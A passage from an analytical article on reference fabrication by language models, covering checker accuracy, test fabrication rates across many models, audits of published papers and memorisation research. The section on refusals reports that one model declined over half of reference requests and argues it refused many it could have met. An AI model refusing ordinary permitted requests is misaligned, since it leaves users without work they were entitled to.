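Counting the probable band as real also changes the ranking. Llama 4 Maverick moves from fourth to second, and Kimi K2.5 falls from sixth to last. Naser calls his rates "conservative estimates" in one passage and "upper bounds" in another, but only "upper bounds" is accurate.

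One correction factor won't suit every model. Liu and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8 search the web for 100 unmatched titles from each of two models. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, 97 were invented or seriously inaccurate, compared with 79 for GPT-5.1, which had far more matches. This difference is expected, because a model that produces more real references gives the checker more to flag by mistake. Suppose a checker wrongly flags 5% of real references and catches every fake. For a model that invents 60 references in 100, it flags 62, of which two are real. For a model that invents 10, it flags 14 or 15, of which four or five are real. Uncorrected rates therefore overstate fabrication more for models that invent fewer references.

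Audits of published papers can use papers from before chatbots were common as a control. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026) measured the share of references in those earlier papers that had no match in the indexes, treated it as the error rate of its own software, and counted only the later increase above that rate as hallucinated. The method works if the error rate would otherwise have stayed the same, which is plausible but hard to prove, and it can't identify which references are fake.

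### How well automatic checkers perform

CiteAudit is a chain of AI agents. The first extracts the fields of a reference. The second compares the reference with those the system has already verified and accepts it if its similarity to one of them is above 0.92, so a copy with one altered author might pass without a search. If there is no close match, another agent runs a Google search and reads the top results, and a judge, the model Gemini 3 Flash, compares the fields. Unresolved references go to a further search of scholarly sources, after which the judge decides.

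Shi and colleagues tested it on 3,356 references from real manuscripts, 467 of which they had labelled fake. Their "fake" label also covers real works listed with the wrong authors. *CiteAnchor* traced 252 of 423 of these fake references to an identifiable work, so most were misdescribed rather than fabricated. In 185 of the 252, only the authors were wrong.

The first five rows of the table come from Shi and colleagues and the last three from *CiteAnchor*, which used the same references.

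| Checker | Fakes caught (of 467) | Real references flagged (of 2,889) | Share of flags that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| CiteAudit with Gemini 3 Flash | 444 | 149 | 75% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 351 | 412 | 46% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 349 | 756 | 32% |
| GPT-5.2 | 366 | 1,379 | 21% |
| GPTZero, a commercial detector | 338 | 1,358 | 20% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna without search | 120 | 54 | 69% |
| CiteAudit with GPT-5.6 Luna | 361 | 120 | 75% |
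| *CiteAnchor*'s own checker with GPT-5.6 Luna | 378 | 54 | 88% |

GPT-5.2 flagged nearly half of the real references in one test set but none of the 3,586 in a second, which combined clean database entries with deliberately altered copies. Shi and colleagues argue that the altered copies are a good substitute for natural errors because GPTZero caught 72% of the fakes in both sets. That comparison leaves out false alarms, where GPT-5.2's results differ most, so checkers also need to be tested on the untidy references that people write.

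CiteAudit's results have also changed. The Decoder's *Hallucinated references are passing peer review at top AI conferences* reported that CiteAudit caught all 467 fakes and flagged only 100 real references, but those figures came from an earlier version of the study with a different first author. The rerun with GPT-5.6 Luna caught far fewer fakes, though it wasn't a strict replication because it used a different model.

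The newer checker does better largely because it compares the fields one by one. When the researchers gave GPT-5.6 Luna the same retrieved records and asked for a single overall judgement, its F1 score, which combines the share of fakes caught with the share of flags that were correct, fell from 0.84 to 0.64. In one case, two of the simpler methods marked the authors as matching even though seven of the ten cited authors were missing from the real paper's list of 13.

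Free tools also raise many false alarms. In *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, Badalova and Mayr (2026) tried five such tools on 104 references they had checked by hand, 33 of which had problems. RefChecker found 32 of the 33 but also flagged 36 of the 71 good references. HalluCiteChecker (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026), designed to run offline on an ordinary laptop, flagged 20 good references and missed 15 bad ones. HalRef flagged 53 of the 71 good references. The sample is small, and 26 of the 33 problems came from one document, so the ranking of the tools is less informative than the number of false alarms they all produced.

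Some evaluations don't measure how often a checker flags genuine references as fabricated. *Hallucination Detector* (2026) reports that its checker flagged 94 of 100 known fabrications, but the test contained no genuine references, so a program that flagged everything would have scored 100.

Naser also trained a classifier that uses only the text of a reference, with clues such as the number of authors and the presence of "et al.", and it labelled 79% of references correctly. But the "hallucinated" examples in its training data included the probable band, so it may have learned to predict which references fail to match an index rather than which are invented.

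A checker's usefulness depends on what share of the references are fake. CiteAudit caught 95% of fakes and wrongly flagged about 5% of real references. If a model writes 1,000 references and invents 400, a checker with those error rates would flag about 380 fakes and 31 real works, which is good enough for comparing models. İlter's 50 survey papers contained 13 fabrications among 9,012 references. The same checker would catch about 12 of those fabrications but also flag about 460 real works.

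## How often references are fabricated in tests and in published papers

Fabrication rates vary widely between language models. When Topaz and colleagues gave 26 models biomedical passages with a reference missing, one model made up a reference in 10.2% of its responses and another in 98.4%. The rates are lower in published papers, usually well under 1% of references, because people choose, check and delete some of the references a model produces. The rates in published papers have been rising even as the models have improved.

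### Twenty-six models without search

In a September 2026 study, Topaz and colleagues tested models from eight developers, released between March 2023 and May 2026. They took 69 passages from published papers in ten fields, including cardiology, oncology and public health, and replaced one reference in each passage with a placeholder. Each model had to supply the missing reference's title, authors, journal, year, and PMID or DOI without searching the web.

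Of the 24,518 responses, 13,580 (55.4%) gave a title that was not in any index. Another 7,581 (30.9%) named a real paper with an identifier that led to it, and 2,948 (12.0%) named a real paper without one. In the remaining 409 (1.7%), the model declined.

The models found a real paper in about 43% of responses, but most of those references contained errors. Even among those with a working identifier, only 48.3% were correct in every field the researchers checked. The journal was right in 97.1% and the year in 95.8%. Most of the errors were in the author lists, where the right first author was typically followed by invented co-authors. Overall, 14.9% of responses were correct in every field.

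The responses all concern the same 69 passages, so they are weaker evidence than the same number of independent responses would be. Allowing for this, Topaz and colleagues put the plausible range for the overall fabrication rate at 50% to 61%.

The average also depends heavily on which models are tested. Mistral's Ministral 3B, a very small model, fabricated references 98.4% of the time and never produced one with a working identifier. Eleven of the 26 models were fully correct in fewer than one response in ten. The five models first released in 2026 did better, fabricating 35.3% of responses and getting every field right in 31.8%. Topaz and colleagues point out that newer models have more recent training data, so some of the improvement may come from having seen more of the relevant papers.

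Larger models gave real references more often than smaller ones from the same developer. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a real paper with a working identifier in 13.1% of responses, compared with 34.6% for the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro. The figures for Meta's Llama 4 models were 2.2% for the smaller Scout and 36.5% for the larger Maverick. Models with downloadable weights did not fabricate references consistently more or less often than proprietary models. The downloadable DeepSeek-R1 fabricated references 33.6% of the time, less often than 10 of the 15 proprietary models, while OpenAI's two downloadable gpt-oss models did so 78.6% and 89.2% of the time.

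Among the strongest models, a simple existence check hides most of the differences:

| Model | Real paper with a working identifier | Authors correct in those | Correct in every field, of all responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.6% | 78.7% | 54.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 75.8% | 68.4% | 48.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 76.6% | 28.7% | 19.9% |

Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 found real papers almost equally often, but Opus was fully correct nearly three times as often because it got the authors right. The difference is too large to be explained by the choice of passages. Opus's fully correct rate of 54.6% was the highest of any model, but it still gave a flawed reference, or none, almost half the time.

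Researchers also tested whether models repeat fabricated references that are already in circulation, using the 50 passages that had carried one in print. When a model fabricated a reference for one of these passages, it generally made up a new one. The models' titles had little in common with the published fakes, and the identifiers overlapped in 0.1% of cases.

### Refusals and the choice of total

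Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest fabrication rate in the study and also declined more than half of the requests. In 1,000 responses at its measured rates, 521 would be refusals, 102 would be fabricated references and 377 would name a real paper. Its fabrication rate is then either

102 / 1,000 = 10.2% of all responses, or

102 / (1,000 − 521) = 21.3% of the responses that gave a reference.

Both figures are correct. The model fabricated a reference in 10.2% of all requests, and 21.3% of the references it gave were fabricated. The higher figure is the relevant one for a user who already has a reference from the model and wants to know how likely it is to be fake.

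Neither number accounts for refused requests that the model could have met. Opus 4.8 named a real paper in 37.7% of responses, while its predecessor Opus 4.6 did so in at least 77.6%. If the newer model can recall papers about as well, which nobody has tested, it refused many requests that it could have met. Claude Sonnet 4.5 fabricated a reference in 13.0% of responses and declined in less than 3%, so it named a real paper in at least 84%. That is about 15 fabricated references for every 100 real papers, compared with 27 for Opus 4.8. Refusals are more useful to people who don't check references, so a user who checks every one might reasonably prefer Sonnet 4.5, although many of its author lists would need correcting.

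Across the whole study, leaving all 409 refusals out of the total raises the fabrication rate only slightly, from 55.4% to 56.3%.

### GhostCite and the disagreement between tests

The number of references scored can also shrink because software can't read some of the answers. *GhostCite* asked 13 models for lists of references in 40 areas of computer science and required a strict machine-readable format. A small ByteDance model, UI-TARS, followed the format less than half the time. Its fabrication rate of 78.64% therefore covers only 11,090 of the roughly 28,800 references requested, and the rate for the rest is unknown.

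Across all 13 models, the researchers extracted 331,809 references and found no matching title for 50.29%. The rate was lowest for DeepSeek-V3.1 (14.23%) and highest for Tencent's Hunyuan-A13B (94.93%). It was 21.84% for Claude Sonnet 4, 50.92% for GPT-5, 59.47% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 79.98% for Grok 4 Fast. The checker seems to have been reliable. Of 400 rejected references the researchers examined, 392 were invalid, and all 400 in a sample of accepted references were genuine.

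Some of the scores reflect the prompt more than the model's memory. Grok 4 Fast fabricated every reference it gave in the artificial intelligence category, and the researchers found that it had made most of them by combining parts of example papers in the prompt. A differently worded request might have produced a much better score.

Three separate studies tested both DeepSeek-V3.1 and Llama 4 Maverick. DeepSeek's fabrication rate was 14.2% in *GhostCite* and 28.9% in Naser's audit, while Llama's was 45.8% in *GhostCite* and 33.5% in Naser's audit. In the biomedical test, DeepSeek gave a real paper with a working identifier in 45.4% of responses and Llama in 36.5%. DeepSeek did better in all three studies, but the gap in fabrication rates was about 32 percentage points in *GhostCite* and about five in Naser's audit. Two models may therefore rank in the same order across tests even when their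 rates change.

The table lists the main reasons why the figures differ.

| What differs | Between which studies | How much it can matter |
|---|---|---|
| Request | Topaz and colleagues removed one reference from a passage, while *GhostCite* asked for a list on a topic | Davis and Mahmoud found more invalid references under stricter citation demands |
| Field | Biomedicine or computer science | *GhostCite*'s averages run from 28.8% for research on language processing to 80.2% for digital libraries |
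| Models | Topaz and colleagues included very small models, while Naser left out the largest | 10.2% to 98.4% within one study |
| Matching rule | *GhostCite* compares titles only, while Naser scores title, authors and year | Naser's 42% falls to about 17% after correction for near misses |
| Denominator | All responses, answered requests, or only references that software could read | 10.2% or 21.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 |

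Fabrication rates can differ widely even within a narrow field. Linardon, Jarman and colleagues (2025), in *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication*, had GPT-4o write literature reviews on three mental disorders. It fabricated 6% of its references on major depression, 28% on binge eating disorder and 29% on body dysmorphic disorder. A study of depression alone would have missed the much higher rates for the other two disorders.

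### Tests of newer models

The models tested are often out of date by the time the results are published. *When Technology Outruns Science* (2026), a survey of 1,845 published evaluations, found that the median model was 474 days old when the evaluation appeared online. In 2026, more than two-thirds of the evaluations covered models that were at least a year old. The newest model tested in *GhostCite*, for example, dates from September 2025.

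The most recent test suggests a large improvement. In *The shelf life of LLM findings*, Queen and Zou (2026) repeated the experiments behind 50 well-known findings about language models, using 20 models released between July 2024 and September 2026. One of the findings was Walters and Wilder's 55% fabrication rate for GPT-3.5. With the same prompts, GPT-6.1-Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 rarely fabricated a reference, though some other models still did.

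Queen and Zou class the original finding as "expired", meaning that their fitted trend had fallen to a fifth or less of the original effect by the end of September 2026. For an original fabrication rate of 55%, that is about 11% or lower. The trend is fitted across models, so an individual model's rate can still be well above it.

This is good news for people who want a few sources on a common subject, because Walters and Wilder's prompts are open requests on topics for first-year students, which a model can answer with well-known works. In the biomedical test, each passage needed a reference for a specific point, and the 2026 models still fabricated 35.3% of the time. The newest models in the two studies are about four months apart, so progress may also explain part of the difference. Nobody seems to have run the September 2026 models on the harder biomedical task.

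Models have improved less at legal citations. *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, from Princeton University's technology policy centre, CITP, concludes that the fabrication rates of free and cheap models are "likely not improving in legal contexts". Queen and Zou's good results were for two leading models, so they don't contradict this. But people who go to court without a lawyer probably use the free versions, so the improvement may be slow to reach them.

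### Published papers before and after ChatGPT

A test shows what a model writes when someone asks for a reference, but researchers have to audit papers to find out how many fabricated references people publish. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* covers 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from three preprint archives (arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN) and PubMed Central, which holds mostly journal articles.

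The researchers first searched two large indexes for each title and found 95.1% of them. A language model then removed entries that weren't academic works and fixed titles the software had parsed badly, which reduced the unmatched share to 1.54%. A Google Scholar search settled some of the rest.

The share of references with no match stayed fairly stable until late 2022, and the researchers count only the excess above that level as hallucinated. In an invented example, if 0.5% of an archive's references had no match in 2021 and 0.8% had none in 2025, the estimate would be 0.3%. The table gives the actual estimates for August 2025.

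| Archive | Main subjects | Excess, as a share of references | Estimated number that month |
|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv | Physics, mathematics, computer science | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv | Biology | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN | Social science, law | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central | Biomedicine | 0.27% | 8,140 |

From these trends, the researchers estimate that the four archives gained 146,932 hallucinated references in 2025. That number is misleadingly precise, and "roughly 150,000" would be fairer. The estimate depends on the trends up to August continuing to the end of the year, and nearly two-thirds of the August total comes from PubMed Central, where the researchers examined a 10% sample. At a rate of 0.27%, that sample would yield well under a thousand hallucinated references a month, so they must have scaled the PubMed Central count up about tenfold.

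They call the estimate conservative because their lenient matching accepts invented titles that closely resemble real ones. The estimate could also be too high. Papers from 2025 cite many works from 2024 and 2025, and indexes tend to be least complete for the newest works, so the unmatched share could rise a little even if language models fabricated no references.

That probably isn't the main explanation, because arXiv subfields with more signs of AI-assisted writing had higher rates (a correlation of 0.44), and so did individual papers with more of these signs.

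Invented references are spread thinly across many papers. On arXiv, the share of papers in which up to a tenth of the references had no match grew by 3.6 percentage points, while the share in which at least half had no match grew by only 0.1. Most of the increase seems to come from otherwise ordinary papers whose authors let one or two false references through, and the researchers conclude that a few bad actors can't account for it.

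### The *Lancet* audit, per paper and per reference

In *Fabricated citations*, a letter to *The Lancet*, Topaz, Roguin and Gupta (2026) searched for individual fabricated references instead of estimating an excess. They checked 2,471,758 open-access papers that entered PubMed Central between January 2023 and 18 February 2026. Software looked up the PMID attached to each reference and compared the registered title with the cited one. Claude 3.5 Haiku then screened out mismatches caused by harmless differences, such as abbreviated titles. The researchers counted a remaining reference as fabricated if its title did not appear in PubMed, Crossref, OpenAlex or Google Scholar.

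The study found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers. Three reviewers checked a sample of 500 entries and estimated the system's precision at 91%, so about one flag in eleven was a mistake. The check could not show how many fabrications the system had missed.

News coverage of the audit used two different rates. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) gives the share of papers with fabricated references, which rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026. The other rate, which rose from about 4 to 56.9, is the number of fabricated references per 10,000 papers, according to an interview with Topaz by 林 (2026) in *AI催生生物医学科研危机？*. One in 277 is about 36 papers per 10,000, so each affected paper in early 2026 contained about 1.6 fabricated references on average.

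The units also matter for review articles. Practical Neurology's *Investigators Find Rising Rate of Fabricated Citations in Biomedical Literature* (2026) lists their fabrication rate as 57% higher than that of other papers, at 16.7 versus 10.6 per 10,000. These rates fit a count of affected papers, which averages 11.4 per 10,000 overall, much better than a count of fabricated references, which averages 16.4. Reviews have longer reference lists, so they have more chances to include at least one fake. A higher rate per paper therefore doesn't mean that any given reference in a review is less trustworthy.

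The audit's two rates are not directly comparable with the 0.27% that *LLM hallucinations in the wild* reports for PubMed Central, because that figure is a share of references. The audit checked 97.1 million references, or about 39 per paper, and at the end of 2025 it found 51.3 fabricated references per 10,000 papers. That is roughly 0.013% of the references checked, so the two studies differ by a factor of about twenty, even though they cover the same archive and nearly the same months.

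Much of the gap probably comes from the *Lancet* audit's reliance on PMIDs. A work that doesn't exist has no PMID, so the audit could count an invented reference only if it carried another paper's number. Invented references without a PMID fell into the 23% that the researchers excluded, which they describe as mostly websites, books and other unindexed material. The excess method would catch those fakes, but it would also count any growth in real works that are hard to find. The true rate for biomedical journals therefore likely lies between the two figures, and the *Lancet* figure looks further from it.

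### Conference papers

*GhostCite* audited 56,381 papers published at eight AI and computer security conferences from 2020 to 2025. Software flagged 2,530 of their 2.2 million references, and 16 research assistants checked these by hand over about a month. More than half were valid, and 490 pointed to websites, code and other non-academic sources. The other 739 were invalid; 603 could not be traced, and 136 had serious errors in the details.

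Those 739 invalid references make up about 0.03% of all the references, but they appear in 604 papers, or 1.07%. The share of affected papers stayed between 0.76% and 0.98% from 2020 to 2024, then jumped to 1.61% in 2025. The researchers describe this as an 80.9% increase, though the number of additional papers is modest. About 235 of the 14,607 papers from 2025 contained an invalid reference, compared with about 130 at the earlier average rate, so only the additional 105 or so need a new explanation.

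Rates for single conferences are less reliable. NDSS, a security conference, had the highest rate at 2.56%, but that is only 18 of 702 papers. The pooled rates for AI conferences (1.08%) and security conferences (1.01%) were nearly the same.

Other reports give counts without a usable total, so they can't be compared with rates. GPTZero found more than 50 hallucinated references in submissions to the 2026 ICLR conference, according to The Decoder. *Nature* estimated that tens of thousands of 2025 publications may contain invalid AI-generated references, according to Retraction Watch.

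### Models, authors and editors

Topaz told 林 that he began the *Lancet* audit after a mistake of his own. He had used a chatbot to polish a commentary, and because he studies AI and knew the risk, he checked the references. One invented reference still got past him, and the journal's editor questioned it. The model, the author and the editor all had a part in whether that reference reached print, and an audit of published papers measures the three together. For references that come from language models, the published rate is roughly

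share of references taken from a model × model's fabrication rate × share of fakes the authors miss × share the editors miss.

Suppose that authors take 5% of their references from a model, the model invents 20% of these, the authors miss 30% of the fakes, and editors miss 85% of the fakes that reach them. The share of published references that are fabricated is then 0.05 × 0.20 × 0.30 × 0.85, or about 0.26%. These numbers are realistic only in their general size. If the model improves and invents only 10%, but authors now take 10% of their references from it, the published rate stays the same. Fabrication in print can therefore rise while models improve, if authors' reliance on them grows faster than the invention rate falls. The tests and audits suggest that this happened between 2023 and 2025.

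Authors differ considerably in how many fabricated references they let through. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* found that arXiv papers with hallucinated references had senior authors with 62.1% fewer earlier publications than those of comparable papers, and that small teams had higher rates than large ones. *GhostCite* surveyed 94 researchers. Of the 75 who used AI tools, 17.3% said they cited papers an AI had suggested without reading them. The sample is small, and people may understate such habits.

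Editorial checks catch only a minority of fabricated references. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* found a much higher rate of hallucinated references in 30,981 manuscripts that arXiv's moderators rejected than in accepted papers, but it estimates that 78.8% of all the non-existent references submitted to arXiv still reached the site. It also traced 2,241 bioRxiv preprints to their journal versions, which still contained 85.3% of the hallucinated references. In *GhostCite*'s survey, 23 of the 30 respondents who reviewed papers said they didn't check references thoroughly.

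Both large audits find that fabricated references increased most steeply from mid-2024, about a year and a half after ChatGPT's release. Topaz attributes the delay to publication, since a biomedical paper usually takes 100 to 200 days from submission to print. That lag would explain a rise in mid-2023, but not one a year later, and it doesn't apply to arXiv, where papers appear soon after submission. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* suggests instead that the rise followed the arrival of AI search and research assistants that compile references automatically. *GhostCite* makes a similar argument about AI agents in 2025. Both explanations are plausible, but neither study has data on which tools the citing authors used.

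Language models may not be responsible for every new fabricated reference. The *Lancet* letter also lists paper mills (businesses that sell ready-made papers) and deliberate misconduct as possible causes. In the interview, Topaz added changes in how journals review papers and how indexes select them. He pointed to one journal where the same two names appeared in one year on 11 papers about unrelated subjects, which together contained 15 fabricated references. That looks more like organised production than carelessness, though a paper mill may use a language model too.

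Some false references are older than chatbots. *GhostCite* found 16 papers that cite AugMix, a well-known machine learning method, under the same wrong title, and traced the error to the "cite" button on OpenReview, a website that hosts conference submissions. In *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025*, a librarian named Tay investigated a non-existent education paper that looked like a typical chatbot invention and found citations to it in papers from 2019 and 2021. He warns that Google Scholar creates entries for works that other papers cite, even when it has no copy of them, which can make a mistake look like a real publication.

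*GhostCite* and *LLM hallucinations in the wild* can allow for such cases because their data go back to 2020. The *Lancet* audit begins in January 2023 and has no earlier period for comparison. But because publication takes time, papers from the first months of 2023 were mostly written before ChatGPT was in wide use. The 2023 rate of about 4 per 10,000 papers is therefore a rough upper limit on the older kinds of error, and it is less than a tenth of the rate in early 2026.

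## Why famous works are recalled and obscure ones are not

The real papers that language models cite tend to be famous. In *GhostCite*, the correct references that recurred most often were to landmark papers such as NeRF in computer graphics, U-Net in computer vision and RAG in language processing. The fabrication rate was higher for newer references, rising from 27.6% among those dated 2000 to 98.8% among those dated 2025. The rate rose steadily through the earlier years, so the rise can't be explained only by the many 2025 papers that came out after the models' training had ended. A more likely reason for the earlier rise is that older papers have had longer to collect citations, and every citing paper in the training data repeats the reference.

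### How repetition turns text into memory

Chang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, observed this process directly. They resumed the training of OLMo, an open model, and slipped in passages about invented subjects such as the fortieth government of Mars, which the model could not have met before. In one version of the experiment, each passage appeared ten times, 100 training steps apart. (A step is one update of the weights.)

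After each appearance in the training text, the model gave the right words a higher probability, which then fell as training moved on to other text. It fell quickly at first and then more slowly, with each doubling of the time since the last appearance erasing roughly the same share of the gain. If the next appearance came soon enough, the gains added up. With enough such appearances, the right words can become the most likely continuation, and the model then produces them.

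Suppose training takes a million steps. A reference that appears in 10,000 documents comes up about every 100 steps, while one that appears in four documents comes up about every 250,000. Chang and colleagues suggest that if the gap is too long, the model never learns the fact, however long training continues, because each gain disappears before the next appearance. They inferred this maximum gap from small models and don't claim to know its exact value. Their seven-billion-parameter model gained more from each appearance than their one-billion-parameter model did, so the maximum gap may be longer for larger models.

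The model also forgot exact repeats faster than paraphrases. This probably favours famous papers too, since people describe them in lectures, blog posts and encyclopedia articles as well as in bibliographies. An obscure paper may appear only in a few bibliographies.

### Frequency, popularity and model size

Kandpal, Deng and colleagues linked repetition to recall for general knowledge in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2022). They studied models with public training data, which let them count the documents relevant to each question. For the question of where the poet Dante was born, they counted documents that mention both Dante and Florence. BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters, correctly answered about 25% of questions with ten relevant documents and more than 55% of those with 10,000. The counts are rough, since only a third of the documents in a hand-checked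 sample contained enough information to answer the question.

Kandpal and colleagues found that people who had the background text did best on questions about rare facts, which suggests that these questions are not simply harder. The researchers also took 100 questions from each frequency band, deleted all the relevant documents (about 30% of the training set) and trained a second model on the rest. The second model did much worse than the first on questions that had lost many documents, but both did badly on questions that had lost only a few. The experiment is therefore good evidence that repetition causes recall of common facts, but weaker evidence about rare ones.

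Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2022), in *When Not to Trust Language Models*, found a similar pattern with a measure that is easier to obtain, the monthly Wikipedia page views of each question's subject. On the 4,000 least popular of their 14,000 questions, a model with six billion parameters scored 15%, one with 20 billion scored 16%, and the much larger GPT-3 scored 19%. Some of those correct answers were probably guesses, because a person's name can suggest their nationality.

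Both teams doubted that larger models would solve the problem. Kandpal and colleagues extended BLOOM's trend line and estimated that a model would need more than 10^18 parameters to match people on rare facts, though their introduction gives an example figure a thousand times smaller. Both figures are far larger than any existing model. Extrapolating that far from one family of models was unreliable, and newer models have done much better on rare Wikipedia facts than the trend implied.

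### Storage capacity and the PMID estimate

A model could also run out of capacity to store facts in its weights. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) measured this capacity by training models from scratch on invented biographies. Each biography gave a person's birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and place of work. The values were random, so the researchers could calculate how many bits of information a model needed to reproduce them. One bit can record the answer to one yes-or-no question.

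Across many sizes and designs, models stored about two bits per parameter when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, and about one bit when each appeared 100 times. When useless text was mixed in so that only one token in eight came from the biographies containing the facts, models trained on each fact 100 times stored a twentieth as much as they did without the useless text. With 1,000 exposures, the amount stored fell by a factor of only 1.3.

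These figures allow a rough estimate for PubMed, which has about 40 million PMIDs. Picking out one number among 40 million takes about 25 bits, because 25 yes-or-no answers can distinguish about 34 million possibilities. Storing a PMID for every paper would then take:

40 million × 25 bits = 1 billion bits

1 billion bits ÷ 2 bits per parameter = 500 million parameters

That is tiny by current standards. The largest open model in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026), which relates factual recall to model size, has 1.6 trillion parameters. The estimate leaves out titles and authors, which the model also needs to match each PMID to the right paper. But even if a full record takes ten times as many bits as its PMID, the total is only five billion parameters.

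The figure of two bits per parameter assumes 1,000 exposures, but most PMIDs probably appear next to their titles only a handful of times in the training text, amid a huge amount of unrelated material. At 100 exposures in Allen-Zhu and Li's diluted mixture, capacity falls to about a twentieth of a bit per parameter, and storing the PMIDs alone would take 20 billion parameters. A large model would still have room for them, so failure is more likely due to too few exposures than to lack of space.

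### Facts that a model stores but fails to recall

A wrong answer doesn't prove that the fact is missing from the model's weights. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To check whether a model had stored a fact, they gave it the original passage, cut off just before the answer. To test recall, they asked short questions without the passage, worded in different ways and in both directions. For example, they might ask where Oasis played its first show, and then which band played its first show at that club.

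GPT-5 and the Gemini 3 models completed 95–98% of the facts in their original context. When these models answered without first writing out their reasoning, they failed to recall about a quarter to a third of the facts. For Gemini 3 Pro, most of the difference between popular and rare facts was in recall:

| Gemini 3 Pro | Most viewed fifth of Wikipedia pages | Least viewed fifth |
|---|---|---|
| Facts stored | 99.5% | 94.5% |
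| Stored facts recalled without reasoning | 84.6% | 63.3% |

Reasoning before the answer recovered 40–65% of the stored facts that models built for reasoning could not recall directly.

The same could be true of references. A model might finish a half-written bibliography entry but fail at what *EconCausal* requires, which is producing the entry from a description of the paper. However, the subject of even a seldom-read Wikipedia page probably appears in training text more often than a paper with four citations, so the 95% storage rate is unlikely to hold for obscure references.

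### References from 38 models

In *Predictable Confabulations*, Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026) tested how frequency and model size affect the accuracy of references. They asked 38 models for ten references on each of 24 topics, ranging from broad subjects with millions of published works to narrow ones with fewer than 50. Software scored the 8,913 references by comparing the title, authors, year, venue and identifier with catalogue records. A wrong field lowered a reference's score, but a field the software couldn't check did not.

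They then fitted a formula to the 16 models whose size they knew and which use all their parameters for every token:

quality = σ(α log₁₀ P + β log₁₀ S + γ)

*P* is the number of parameters, *S* is the number of published works on the topic, and α, β and γ are estimated from the data. The function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, rising slowly at first, then faster, then slowly again. Together, *P* and *S* account for 60% of the variation in quality across four model families, and 74–94% within a single family.

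In a simpler straight-line version, a model with ten times as many parameters scored about 0.22 higher within Meta's Llama family. Across the four families, scores were about 0.08 higher on topics with ten times as many published works, so matching the gain from a tenfold increase in model size would take a literature roughly 600 times larger. This is more encouraging than the results of Mallen and colleagues, at least for developers who can afford larger models.

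The number of works on a topic is only an indirect measure of how often any one reference appears in training text. A broad topic also makes the task easier, because a model can list ten famous works. On a topic with fewer than 50 works, ten correct references would cover more than a fifth of the literature. Smith and colleagues' result is therefore better evidence about well-covered subjects than about famous papers.

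### Niimi's hundred records

Niimi (2025), in *Hallucinations in Bibliographic Recommendation*, looked at individual papers instead. He asked GPT-4.1 for five recent papers on each of 20 computer science topics and checked the 100 records by hand in Google Scholar. Fifteen were fully correct, 68 described real papers but contained errors, and 17 were invented. *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models*, which he revised in 2026, analyses the same records field by field.

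For the real papers, software scored how closely each generated record matched the true one, with 1 as a perfect match. This score correlated strongly (0.75) with the logarithm of the paper's citation count. The correlation covers 81 records, although the hand check found 83 real papers. The score is also lenient, since one record with invented co-authors, journal, volume and pages still got 0.80.

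Niimi also split all 100 records at the median of 818 citations and compared the two groups on a scale where an invented record scores 0 and a fully correct one scores 2. The high-citation group averaged 1.245 and the low-citation group 0.725. Much of that gap arises because invented records score 0 and have no citations. The averages imply that at least 14 of the 17 invented records were in the low-citation group. Without the invented records, the gap shrinks from 0.52 to between 0.16 and 0.33. The correlation of 0.75 is better evidence because it doesn't have this problem.

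### The two thresholds

Niimi fitted an S-shaped curve to the similarity scores after rescaling them so that the worst match among the real papers counted as 0 and the best as 1:

rescaled similarity = 1 / (1 + e^(2.360 − 0.523 × ln citations))

| Citations | Value on the fitted curve |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.24 |
| 90 | 0.50 |
| 1,000 | 0.78 |
| 1,248 | 0.80 |
| 25,000 | 0.95 |

The curve's midpoint, at 90 citations, only marks the level halfway between the worst and best matches in this sample. He describes it as the point where the model starts to shift from composing records to remembering them, but a different worst match would move it, and the curve rises smoothly on both sides.

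Niimi took the second threshold, 1,248 citations, from a single paper rather than from the fitted curve. Many scores cluster near 1 at around that level, and the least-cited paper in the cluster was a 2021 study of deep learning for tabular data. The fitted curve gives a score of only 0.80 at 1,248 citations. The example shows that GPT-4.1 could reproduce a record almost perfectly at that level, but not that it usually did. Niimi's table of errors includes four papers with more citations, between 2,613 and 19,612.

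The two thresholds resemble the 100 and 1,000 exposures in Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments, but the match is probably a coincidence. Some citing papers never enter the training data, while others appear there in several copies. Niimi also collected the citation counts in October 2025, 16 months after the model's training cutoff, so the counts include citations the model could not have seen.

The curve also looks better at the low end because the model chose the papers. When it failed to recall an obscure title, it invented a record, which has no citation count and drops out of the fit. The value of 0.24 at ten citations therefore describes only papers whose titles the model produced. The model would probably do worse on a random paper with ten citations. Known-item requests would avoid this problem.

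*Hierarchical Memorization* covers only one model and one field. It cites *Distortion Instead of Hallucination* (2026), which tested GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash on similar requests, as evidence that fabrication persists in other models, but this doesn't confirm the thresholds.

### Which fields a model learns first

Niimi also checked seven fields in each of the 68 partly wrong records. Titles and first authors became more accurate as citations rose, starting at fairly low counts. Co-authors and journal names were almost always wrong below about 1,000 citations and improved above that. Volume and page numbers stayed unreliable even for highly cited papers.

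He attributes this to where people mention each fact. A blog post may give a paper's title and first author, but hardly anyone writes page numbers outside a bibliography. Topaz and colleagues found that models often follow the right first author with invented co-authors, which fits this order.

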